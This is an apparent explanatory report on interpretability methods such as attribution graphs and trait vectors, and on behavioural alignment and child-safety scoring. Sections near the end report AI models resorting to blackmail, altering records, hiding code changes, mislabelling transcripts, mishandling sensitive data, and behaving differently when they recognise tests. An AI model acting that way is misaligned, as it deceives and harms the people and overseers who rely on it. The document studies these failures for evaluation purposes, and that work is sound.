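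The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a good deal of what the neurons do. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute for a small 18-layer research model without any corrections, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had limited the test to prompts that the original got right without high confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures are hard to compare.

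The researchers can remove the discrepancy for a single prompt. They add an error term wherever the substitute differs from the original and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from earlier ones. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar construction, points out that this holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also no evidence that the substitute works like the original, since the researchers added whatever was needed to make the outputs match.

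With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. The connection from source feature s to target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active the source is and w(s→t) is the weight between them. If a Texas feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2. All the contributions to a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its total input.

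The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software therefore removes the features and connections with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then manually label each remaining feature by reading texts on which it is active, and group features with similar roles. One feature in the Texas group, for example, responds to texts about law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part matters for this prompt.

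In the finished graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote a group that favours naming some capital city. This group and the "Texas" group together promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

### Replacing Texas with California

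The graph describes the substitute, so at this stage it is a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. Each feature corresponds to a pattern of numbers in Haiku's activations, so they could weaken or strengthen a concept by changing the activations along that pattern. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring the results.

They first suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" but hardly affected the group that favours naming a capital, and Haiku answered with capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened the capital-naming group but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the capital-naming group, Haiku continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

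They then drew a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is equivalent to setting h to 10 and getting 11. The prompt still said Dallas, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. The result is strong evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the two-step route and how much from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues also tried replacements that were not American states. Some of these required a stronger intervention to change the answer, perhaps because they fitted less naturally into the mechanism.

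The same method also showed in detail how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum, but when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as expected if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such numerical patterns.

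### How much of the original the graph captures

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation. But they point out that the graph directly explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the two work alike. A substitute can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons, as program B would if someone used it as a model of program A. The test is only partly independent of the substitute, because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento" but the features the researchers changed belong to the substitute.

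Ameisen and colleagues measured how alike the two are by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. For the research model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In a separate comparison, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graph is therefore a useful guide to where to intervene, but a long chain of steps in it needs more checking than a short one.

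The substitute may even take fewer steps than the original model. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, a version built separately for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer version compressed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. The compressed graph is much easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model does go through the longer process.

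The interventions are also weaker tests than they could be. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and used the one with the largest effect. Eftekharizadeh's standard forbids this, because a researcher who chooses the layer where an intervention works learns little from its success. This objection is weaker for the Dallas result, where the graph predicted a specific word, than for experiments where researchers check only whether some quantity goes up or down.

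### Prompts the method can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures come from copying the attention patterns instead of explaining them. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year, because that part of the computation determined which option the model attended to. Other failures come from the error terms. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted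 almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

People also make mistakes when they label features. In the addition problem, the researchers could check each feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabelled several when they relied on text examples alone. They had mistaken a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every case of a concept such as harm or refusal, so similar mistakes would be harder to find there.

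Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can see a graph's main mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for interventions. Each graph explains the choice of one token. At that rate, reading the graphs for a 300-token answer would take at least 300 hours, not counting the time needed to test the connections.

### When a failed intervention means little

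A model may use a state even if changing that state has no effect on the output. For example, suppose a program C first checks whether h equals x + x. Normally it does, and C outputs h + 1, like A. If it doesn't, C discards h and outputs x + x + 1. When x = 3, C therefore outputs 7 even if an experimenter sets h to 0 or 10, just as B does. The experimenter could discover that C uses h in an ordinary run only by disabling both the check and the fallback calculation before changing h.

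Language models can behave somewhat like program C. Barez and colleagues mention the hydra effect, in which other parts of a model compensate for one that researchers have disabled. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" could be such a backup if the Texas route failed. This is why, when a test fails, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that a causal role is "not established". The model might use the information in another form, or through parts that the researchers didn't touch.

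A successful intervention is easier to interpret, but it doesn't guarantee control over the model. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify a real mechanism and still fail to change the behaviour reliably. They also warn that a change that works in one model or setting may not work in another.

### Automating the graph

According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since collaborated to replicate and extend the method. The most direct attempt to reduce the human work is *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which automates the process from drawing the graph to describing its parts.

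The system works on the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder first. For each neuron in the graph, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model proposes a description of each group. A second model predicts the group's profile from the description alone, and the description is scored by how accurate the prediction is. On a version of the Dallas problem with groups chosen by people, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, against 0.78 for a human expert's. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the automatic ones averaged 0.81 and the expert's 0.65.

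Arora and colleagues then ran the whole system on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group that the system had labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with naming capitals made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. These results agree with an earlier manual analysis of the same model. Still, "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, perhaps because there was a backup route or because some of the information about Texas was in neurons that the system had put in other groups.

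They also analysed a prompt in which a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. The model gave dangerous medical advice in 28% of runs. This rose to 88% when the researchers switched off a group that responded to the word "pills" and normally steered the model towards safety, and to 90% when they doubled the activity of a group that responded to "ridiculous". The interventions also had some side effects, as incoherent answers rose from 5% of runs to 21% in the first case and 13% in the second.

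This is real progress in reducing the work of drawing and labelling graphs, and Arora and colleagues repeated some of the analyses on a model with 32 billion weights. But their description scores measure how well a label predicts a group's profile. To find out whether the group matters for an answer, researchers still have to switch it off and check whether the answer changes.

### Do users and regulators need the mechanism?

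Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about what counts as an explanation of a complex system long before language models existed. Many of them use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which a system such as human vision can be explained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places attribution graphs at the middle level.

| Marr's level | Question | Answer for the Dallas prompt |
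|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute? | The capital of the state that a city is in, because the prompt asks for it |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Dallas to Texas to Austin, together with a shortcut |
| Implementational | Which parts carry out the steps? | Particular neurons and weights |

Programs A and B have the same explanation at the computational level but different explanations at the algorithmic level. Probes provide evidence about the representations at the algorithmic level, and interventions about the steps.

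The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021) that whether a system is opaque depends on who is asking and what they need to know. Operators and people affected by decisions mostly ask what a system does and why, meaning which facts about the world make its output appropriate. One such fact might be that people with a certain level of debt have often defaulted. An account at the computational level can answer these questions, so on this view a refused loan applicant doesn't need to know the mechanism. Developers who have to repair or improve a system need accounts at the lower levels, because they ask how it works and where in the system this happens.

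Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. London thinks careful testing of accuracy can justify using an opaque system in the same way. But philosophers such as Carl Craver, who writes about neuroscience, hold that a model has not explained a phenomenon if it predicts it without describing the parts that produce it.

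The disagreement matters in practice when a system receives inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose that program A can store h only as a number from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 if h gets larger. A and B both give the right answer for every whole number x from 0 to 127. When x is 128, h should be 256 but becomes 0, so A outputs 1 while B outputs 257. A tester who had tried only those first 128 inputs would have no reason to prefer B. Someone who knew that A depended on h, and how A stored it, could have predicted the failure.

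Barez and colleagues consider knowledge of a model's mechanism necessary when a guarantee has to hold beyond the tested inputs, as it does here. They also consider it necessary when a model's output conceals its intentions, or when somebody needs to verify that a model lacks a capability, because a test that fails to reveal a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. These cases matter to developers and to regulators who license a system for wide use. London's comparison with aspirin is weaker here, because a drug trial can sample the kinds of patients who will take the drug, but tests of a chatbot leave most of Ashby's cells empty.

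The case for demanding that companies explain mechanism today is much less convincing. An attribution graph that contains no sign of deception doesn't rule deception out, because the relevant computation may be in the error terms or the unexplained attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their present methods found no problem in a model, this should count as only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed one.

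## Alignment and safety scores computed from behaviour

Tracing a model's mechanism is slow and often fails, so organisations that assess AI systems mostly measure what the systems do and summarise the results in a score. Many call it an alignment score, but they don't all measure the same thing. Pinecone (2025), a database company, uses "alignment" for agreement between an answer and a reference answer, so naming Barcelona as the capital of Spain should lower the score. Mastra, which makes tools for building AI applications, uses it for how fully a response follows its prompt. In its example, code gets 0.35 because it lacks the validation, error handling and documentation the user requested. When an AI laboratory calls a model aligned, it usually means the model is honest and avoids harmful conduct. A chatbot that fully answered a request for instructions to make a weapon would do well on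 Mastra's measure and badly on a laboratory's.

To interpret a score, a reader needs to know what the testers sampled, who judged it and how they turned the judgements into a number. None of the scores below use a model's activations, although some researchers do compute scores from activations.

### Clarity's alignment score

Clarity is a startup that sells software for adapting AI products to individual users. In *The Alignment Score*, its chief executive, Robert Ta, describes the company's main metric as a measure of how well an AI's output serves a specific user. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four dimensions. Relevance measures whether the answer addressed what the user needed, not just the literal question. Coherence measures whether the AI stays consistent across sessions. Depth measures whether it told the user something new, and fit measures whether the answer suited the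 user's expertise, style and goals.

The score is a weighted average of the four. For a financial adviser, Ta suggests weights of 0.25 for relevance, 0.25 for coherence, 0.30 for depth and 0.20 for fit. In his example, the dimensions score 0.82, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.53:

0.25 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.53 = 0.70

The weights Ta suggests for customer support also give 0.70, and those for a learning product give 0.68. The result therefore depends much more on the four dimension scores than on the weights, but he explains less about how to obtain those scores. He suggests using a language model to judge relevance and coherence, and says that fit requires stored information about the user. He doesn't compare the language model's ratings with the users' own.

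Ta also defines the score differently elsewhere. *Measuring What Matters* combines depth, relevance, tone and whether the answer takes account of what the user already knows. *The Missing Metric in Your AI Dashboard* uses the user's intent, preferences, context and beliefs, while *How to Measure AI Alignment at Scale* uses beliefs, goals and context. The formula in *The Alignment Score, Explained* instead rates Clarity's stored profile of the user on how consistent it is, whether it is improving and how much it contains. A profile can be detailed and consistent but wrong, so a product could score well on two of these components while misunderstanding the user.

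The scale changes too. In Ta's *Self-Model API*, a new user starts at 0.5, which means "no understanding yet". In *The Missing Metric*, a score below 0.5 means that the AI is actively working against the user's needs. But Ta writes in *Alignment Scoring for Non-Engineers* that most AI products score between 0.3 and 0.5. On a single scale, this would mean that most AI products work against their users, which Ta presumably doesn't believe, so scores from the different versions can't be compared.

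His main evidence for the score is that it predicts retention (whether users keep using a product). He reports correlations with retention of 0.7 to 0.8 for alignment and 0.4 to 0.5 for accuracy "in the products I have studied". Elsewhere he gives 0.78 and 0.73 for alignment, and 0.23 and 0.21 for accuracy. He doesn't provide the data or say how many products or users these figures cover.

Even if the figures are right, they may not show that the score measures understanding. One version of the score includes whether the user came back after an interaction, which is also what retention measures, so it would tend to predict retention even if its other components were useless. Ta also advises companies to adjust the weights or scoring criteria if the correlation falls below 0.6. That is a reasonable way to build a forecast, but a company would then have to test the forecast on users whose data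 it hadn't used for the adjustment.

Ta acknowledges some of these limits, writing that reasonable observers can disagree about alignment, that scores for new users are unreliable and that the metric has no industry benchmark. But he also advises salespeople to say that a score of 0.85 means the product understands users 85% of the time, against an industry average of 0.4. The score is a weighted average of several ratings, so it does not measure how often the product understands users, and it is unclear where an industry average would come from without a benchmark. Until Clarity publishes a fixed method and a validation study, the score is best treated as the company's own claim about its product.

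### Stored beliefs about the user

Clarity's software keeps a profile of each user, which it calls a self-model. The profile describes the user, not the AI. It consists of statements such as "Prefers concise answers", each with a confidence value and the observations behind it. Ta says in *How Self-Models Work* that users can see, correct and delete the profile's contents. This is useful because an investor, for example, could discover that her financial app has wrongly recorded her as cautious, and fix it.

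Ta, in *How to Build Trust in Enterprise AI*, goes further and says that the AI "explains reasoning" by showing the beliefs and evidence that led to a recommendation. But his sample code only joins the belief statements together and adds them to the language model's prompt. It leaves out the confidence values, so the prompt doesn't distinguish firm beliefs from tentative ones. The model may also ignore the beliefs, just as program B stored h without using it. A developer could delete the belief that the investor is cautious and run the same request several times to see whether the recommendation changes. This would show whether the belief affected the output, but not how the model used it.

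### The margin of error on 20 interactions

Ta suggests that a company without Clarity's software estimate its score by sampling 20 recent interactions. Someone rates each one 1 if the user got what he needed and 0 if he didn't, and the average is the score. Suppose that 8 of the 20 get a 1, which gives a score of 0.40. For a proportion p from n interactions, the usual approximate 95% interval is

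p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The range here is 0.40 ± 0.21, or about 0.19 to 0.61. On Ta's scale, that runs from a product that is "guessing" to one whose personalisation users notice.

Ta advises a team that scores 0.40 to aim for 0.55 in the next quarter, which means 11 good interactions out of 20 instead of 8. Reaching that target would not show that the product had improved, because 0.55 is well within the interval. If the true rate of good interactions were still 40%, the team would reach it about one time in eight, and if the rate had risen to 55%, the team would still miss the target about four times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement, the team would need to rate roughly 170 interactions each quarter.

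These calculations assume the interactions are independent and randomly sampled. Twenty interactions with the same two users would provide less evidence about other users than twenty interactions with different users. A larger sample also can't correct for a rater who misjudges what users needed.

### Different failures with the same average

Suppose one tutoring product scores 0.9 on relevance, coherence and depth but 0.3 on fit, because its explanations are too advanced for most pupils. Another scores 0.75 on all four. With equal weights, both have an alignment score of 0.75. A school should probably not give the first product to beginners, though it might suit advanced pupils very well. Its developers know what to fix, while the second product's developers have no obvious weakness to fix first.

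Clarity's software reports the four dimensions and identifies the weakest, so a company that uses it can see the difference, but a customer who hears only the overall score can't. Averaging over users causes the same problem. Ta gives the example of a system that scores 0.92 for its most active users and 0.54 for new ones, who may leave before anyone notices that it serves them badly.

### Agreement with experts' criteria

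*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "expert alignment" differently, to mean whether an AI's explanation relies on the considerations an expert would use. One of its seven tasks is to predict whether a patient will soon develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each task, OpenAI's o3 model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature, and one expert in the field corrected it.

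GPT-4o then scores each explanation. It splits the explanation into separate claims, discards those that are unsupported or irrelevant, and compares the rest with the experts' criteria. A claim gets 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Discarded claims also get 0, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims.

Suppose a model outputs the explanation that a patient is at high risk because he is 37, has low blood pressure, has high glucose and looks distressed. Low blood pressure is one of the criteria, so that claim gets 1. Age is also a criterion, but the threshold is 65, so the claim about age might get 0.5. If the other two claims get 0, the explanation scores 1.5 / 4, or 0.375.

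Havaldar and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 examples per task. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.73, depending on the model, task and prompt. Overall, the scores were only weakly related to accuracy, so a model that gave correct answers did not necessarily cite what experts would.

Havaldar and colleagues, unlike Ta, published a check of their method. Annotators reviewed GPT-4o's scores for 211 claims and gave them an average accuracy of 0.92. Their agreement with one another was lower, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.405. Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When nearly every label is "accurate", people often agree by chance, which may partly explain the low kappa. The annotators were doctoral students in machine learning,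 but an expert in each field also reviewed 10 to 20 claims and largely agreed with the scores.

Havaldar and colleagues treat expert alignment as separate from faithfulness. A model could predict sepsis from the ward a patient is in, then write an explanation about age and blood pressure that scores 1 for expert alignment. GPT-4o receives only the input and the explanation, so a high score shows that the model writes like an expert, although they say the method measures whether it "thinks like an expert".

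### Safety ratings for children

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes how the organisation rates AI products that children and teenagers use. Its researchers pose as teenagers of different temperaments, where possible on accounts registered to minors. They often repeat a prompt to see how much the answers vary. They assess the product against eight principles, including fairness and responsible use of data. They also test for severe harms, such as encouraging suicide or eating disorders.

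The overall rating runs from Minimal to Unacceptable, depending on how severe and how likely each harm is. A limited harm never raises the risk above Moderate, even if the testers expect it to happen. A severe harm makes the risk High even if it is unlikely, and Unacceptable if it is infrequent. Common Sense Media does not average the ratings for the eight principles, because good performance in some areas could then offset life-threatening failures in others.

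This avoids the problem with the two tutoring products, but the final rating is a judgement rather than the result of a formula, so another panel might rate the same evidence differently. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which carries out the assessments, also receives money from makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, though it says it has complete editorial independence. It lists ChatGPT 5 as High risk, Claude as Moderate and Grok as Unacceptable.

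Common Sense Media currently requires products to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. A product that detected 19 out of 20 would meet this threshold in the test, but because of sampling error, its true rate could easily be much lower. A tester would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 95%.

KORA, an independent child-safety benchmark, automates much of this work. For KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, an AI system played a child and chatted with 11 popular apps, and another AI system graded each conversation 0, 1 or 2. Each app had four conversations for each of 26 risks, or 104 in total. Each app also went through 22 checks of its design, including its sign-up process and account settings. KORA combined the two parts into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to E.

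No app got an A, and 47% of the 1,144 conversations failed. Ten of the apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a word of caution. The apps looked safer in the design checks than in the conversations, and a parent who sees only the combined score would miss that difference. The scores for single risks are also much less certain than the total. An app that fails a quarter of conversations about one risk would still have a 32% chance of passing all four test conversations about it.

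KORA acknowledges that its artificial child may not talk as real children do. The conversations are also too short to show a child becoming attached to an app over several weeks, and KORA ran them only in English in the United States.

### Behavioural audits by laboratories

AI laboratories use a similar method to test their own models. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source testing tool, in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario, and an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools while the model being tested responds. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for conduct such as deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Anthropic says people then review the most worrying transcripts.

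Anthropic's internal audit consists of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, scored on roughly 30 dimensions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method. The public version is smaller, with 362 scenarios, according to *Petri*, a summary from the same website. In tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, three models from different companies scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's peculiarities, but not of mistakes that all three make.

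Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as its "most aligned model to date" on its internal audit, where it scored better than several earlier models, including Mythos 5. This claim describes how the models behaved in simulated scenarios.

An alignment or safety score given by an AI judge also depends on how well the judge recognises bad conduct. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations about suicide, domestic violence and other risks, a GPT-4o judge gave the same rating as a consensus of clinicians in 94.2% of 6,751 comparisons. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026), three judge models agreed 85.3% of the time on whether answers were suitable for young users. The *K-Bench* result is better evidence that a judge is accurate, because AI judges can agree with one another and all be wrong.

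### Why a good score may not carry over to real use

Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, so a perfect score does not mean that harmful behaviour has disappeared in general. In earlier Anthropic tests, AI models working in simulated companies had opportunities to commit blackmail or cause other serious harm. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 4 models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, while every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward gets a perfect score. But in new simulated settings, Anthropic still found AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript.

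A test that scores only task completion can also miss unsafe behaviour. Singapore AISI (2026) reports on a joint test with its Korean counterpart in which AI agents handled sensitive data. None of the three agents was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Agents often completed a task but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people.

Independent testers also find it hard to know how closely their scenarios resemble real use. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data, because only the companies can see what children ask and when the children seem distressed.

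Developers can also make a score less informative by training or adjusting a system to do well on the test. Ta warns of this risk for Clarity's score, and Common Sense Media points out that a company can improve a benchmark result without removing the underlying harms. *K-Bench* protects its test materials so that developers cannot optimise for them directly. KORA publishes its test and encourages companies to run it on their own products. This helps small companies find problems, but also makes it easier for them to fix only what the test checks.

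Higher scores after training can still reflect a real improvement. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, Anthropic achieved equivalent gains by training models on fictional stories in which a person faces an ethical dilemma. The stories were less like the test scenarios, so these gains are more likely to carry over to other situations than gains from training on near-copies of the test.

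Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model behaves badly in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, testers will observe bad behaviour in only 4% of them. Running ten times as many tests would estimate the 4% more precisely, but the rate in real use would still be 10%. Tests could also overestimate bad behaviour, if a model behaves worse in them because it assumes the scenario is fictional and harmless.

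IT Brief New Zealand describes models' awareness of being tested as a long-standing problem in alignment testing. Singapore AISI found signs in its 2026 test that agents were aware of being in a simulation. It is unclear how much such awareness distorts published scores. Anthropic has also found signs in activations of awareness that models don't express, which a judge who reads only transcripts will miss.

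### What scores are useful for

Many of these problems matter less when testers compare systems than when they predict how often one system will fail in real use. If testers use the same scenarios and the same judge for two models, an unusually hard scenario affects both. *K-Bench* compared 125 configurations of 33 models in this way. Instructions to act more like a therapist helped mainly the weaker models, while settings that made models reason for longer did not improve results on average. A developer can use such findings without knowing what happens inside the models. But the comparison can mislead if one model recognises tests more often than the other or has been trained on similar scenarios.

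A company that repeats a test after each update can also notice when its product gets worse, as long as it keeps the test and the judge the same and uses a large enough sample. Ta's advice to watch scores over time is therefore sensible, although his 20 interactions are too few.

Tests are most convincing when they reveal a failure, because a single bad conversation proves that a product can fail in that way, which even a hundred good ones can't rule out. KORA found that Meta AI had referred a teenager with anorexia to a crisis hotline that had been disconnected since 2023. Meta can recognise that this is dangerous without tracing the mechanism behind it, and can test whether a correction works.

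Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares such ratings to independent crash tests for cars. A buyer can choose a safer car without understanding how its frame absorbs an impact, and manufacturers who want good ratings have a reason to build safer cars. The argument is persuasive because ratings can work without anyone explaining how the product works. A chatbot rating could protect a child if it led her parents to choose a safer chatbot or put pressure on a company to improve a dangerous one. Common Sense Media does not offer evidence that its ratings have had this effect.

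The comparison is weaker if the product can recognise the test. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A company can also change a chatbot after testers have rated it, which is why KORA calls each of its scores a snapshot.

A rating also needs a specific purpose. Sarah Myers West, quoted on the AI Now Institute's website, points out that a drug is tested for a particular illness, dose and type of patient rather than judged safe in general. Common Sense Media's ratings partly meet this standard because they concern young people. A parent could use them to help choose a chatbot for a twelve-year-old, but a bank could not use them to tell whether the same model would treat loan applicants fairly.

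## Trait scores read from activations and shown to users

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab compute scores for traits such as sycophancy and toxicity from a model's activations, and show them to ordinary users in a chart beside the chat. Scores computed from transcripts can't reflect anything a model leaves out of its replies, and the researchers argue that a model may be inclined to flatter a user before its text shows any sign of it.

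*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) introduced the chart. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) introduced a version that updates during a conversation.

### From contrasting prompts to a trait vector

The scores depend on a *trait vector*, a list of numbers that represents how a model's activations differ between replies that show a trait and replies that show its opposite. To find the vector for empathy, the researchers had the language model Claude write five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair asking for compassion and care and the other for detachment. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job. The model under study, a version of Meta's Llama, answered every question under every instruction, which produced 400 replies.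 GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the requested trait.

They averaged the activations over each remaining reply, then averaged the results separately for the compassionate and detached replies. The trait vector v is the compassionate average minus the detached average. Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels much of what relates to the topic, and the difference should mostly reflect empathy.

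In the 2026 version, the software takes the activation a at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts its reply. The score is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The numerator is the sum of the products of each number in a and the matching number in v. The denominator is the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

### What a score of 1.5 means

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If a = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1), then a · v = 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and ‖v‖² = 1² + 1² = 2, so s = 1.5. The activation consists of 1.5 copies of v, or (1.5, 1.5), plus a remainder of (0.5, −0.5) that has no component along v.

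If v is the vector for sycophancy, its length is the distance between the average activation for sycophantic replies and the average for honest ones. An activation that scores 2.5 is one length of v further towards sycophancy than one that scores 1.5. A score of 1.5 doesn't mean that the model is 150% sycophantic, and it isn't a probability. You can't tell from the score alone whether the activation is closer to the sycophantic average or the honest one. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and v is (1, 1), which gives a score of 1.5. If the averages are (3, 2) for sycophantic replies and (2, 1) for honest ones, the activation is the same as the honest average. If the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 0), v and the score don't change, but the activation is now the same as the sycophantic average.

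The formula measures from zero, so readers need to know what ordinary conversations score, but the chart doesn't show this. It labels positive scores "sycophantic" and negative ones "honest", although nothing in the formula makes zero neutral. The software also divides each positive score by the highest score from simulated conversations designed to push the trait to its extreme, and scales negative scores the same way. A sycophancy score of "40%" therefore means 40% of that maximum, not that 40% of the replies are flattering.

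### What the validation tested

To validate the 2026 scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write 100 sets of instructions for each trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10, such as empathy at level 3. They combined each set with 20 questions and computed Llama's scores. A straight-line fit between the scores and the requested levels had an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the instructions. Their ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point on average.

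This is good evidence that the scores track the instructions Llama receives, but not that they track its behaviour, because the software computes each score before the reply exists and the three people rated instructions, not replies. Llama usually follows its instructions roughly, so a higher empathy score probably goes with warmer replies. But users need a warning most when a model departs from its instructions, and the validation didn't cover those cases.

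R² is also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the model layer with the best fit and took half of the questions from the set they had used to build the vectors. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change R², so we can't use it to check whether zero is in the right place.

In another check, the researchers simulated conversations with messages designed to bring out each trait. When Llama acted as an ordinary assistant, messages meant to elicit empathy raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those meant to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make Llama sycophantic or the score barely detects sycophancy, and someone would have to read the replies to find out which.

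### Designing a companion with the chart

In the 2025 experiment, 80 people each wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model. They predicted the chatbot's traits, then chatted with it for ten minutes and could revise their instructions. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a chart of the trait scores computed from their instructions, and the others saw only definitions of the traits.

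Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. They did have some sense of how their instructions would affect the chatbots, since their predictions for empathy correlated with the scores at 0.68.

Karny and colleagues' conclusion that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave depends on the scores being right. The validation for this version was much weaker, with only 25 sets of instructions per trait. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five of the eight trait vectors, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement and 0.34 for hallucination. Four of the 11 discrepancies come from those three weaker vectors. Shorter instructions also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. The researchers say that converting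 the participants' ratings to the scale of the scores may have made their predictions look more extreme than they were.

The chart made no measurable difference to how people designed their chatbots. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for those who didn't, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. Participants still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. One participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that honesty wasn't a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. The chart gave a useful warning in that case, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it would.

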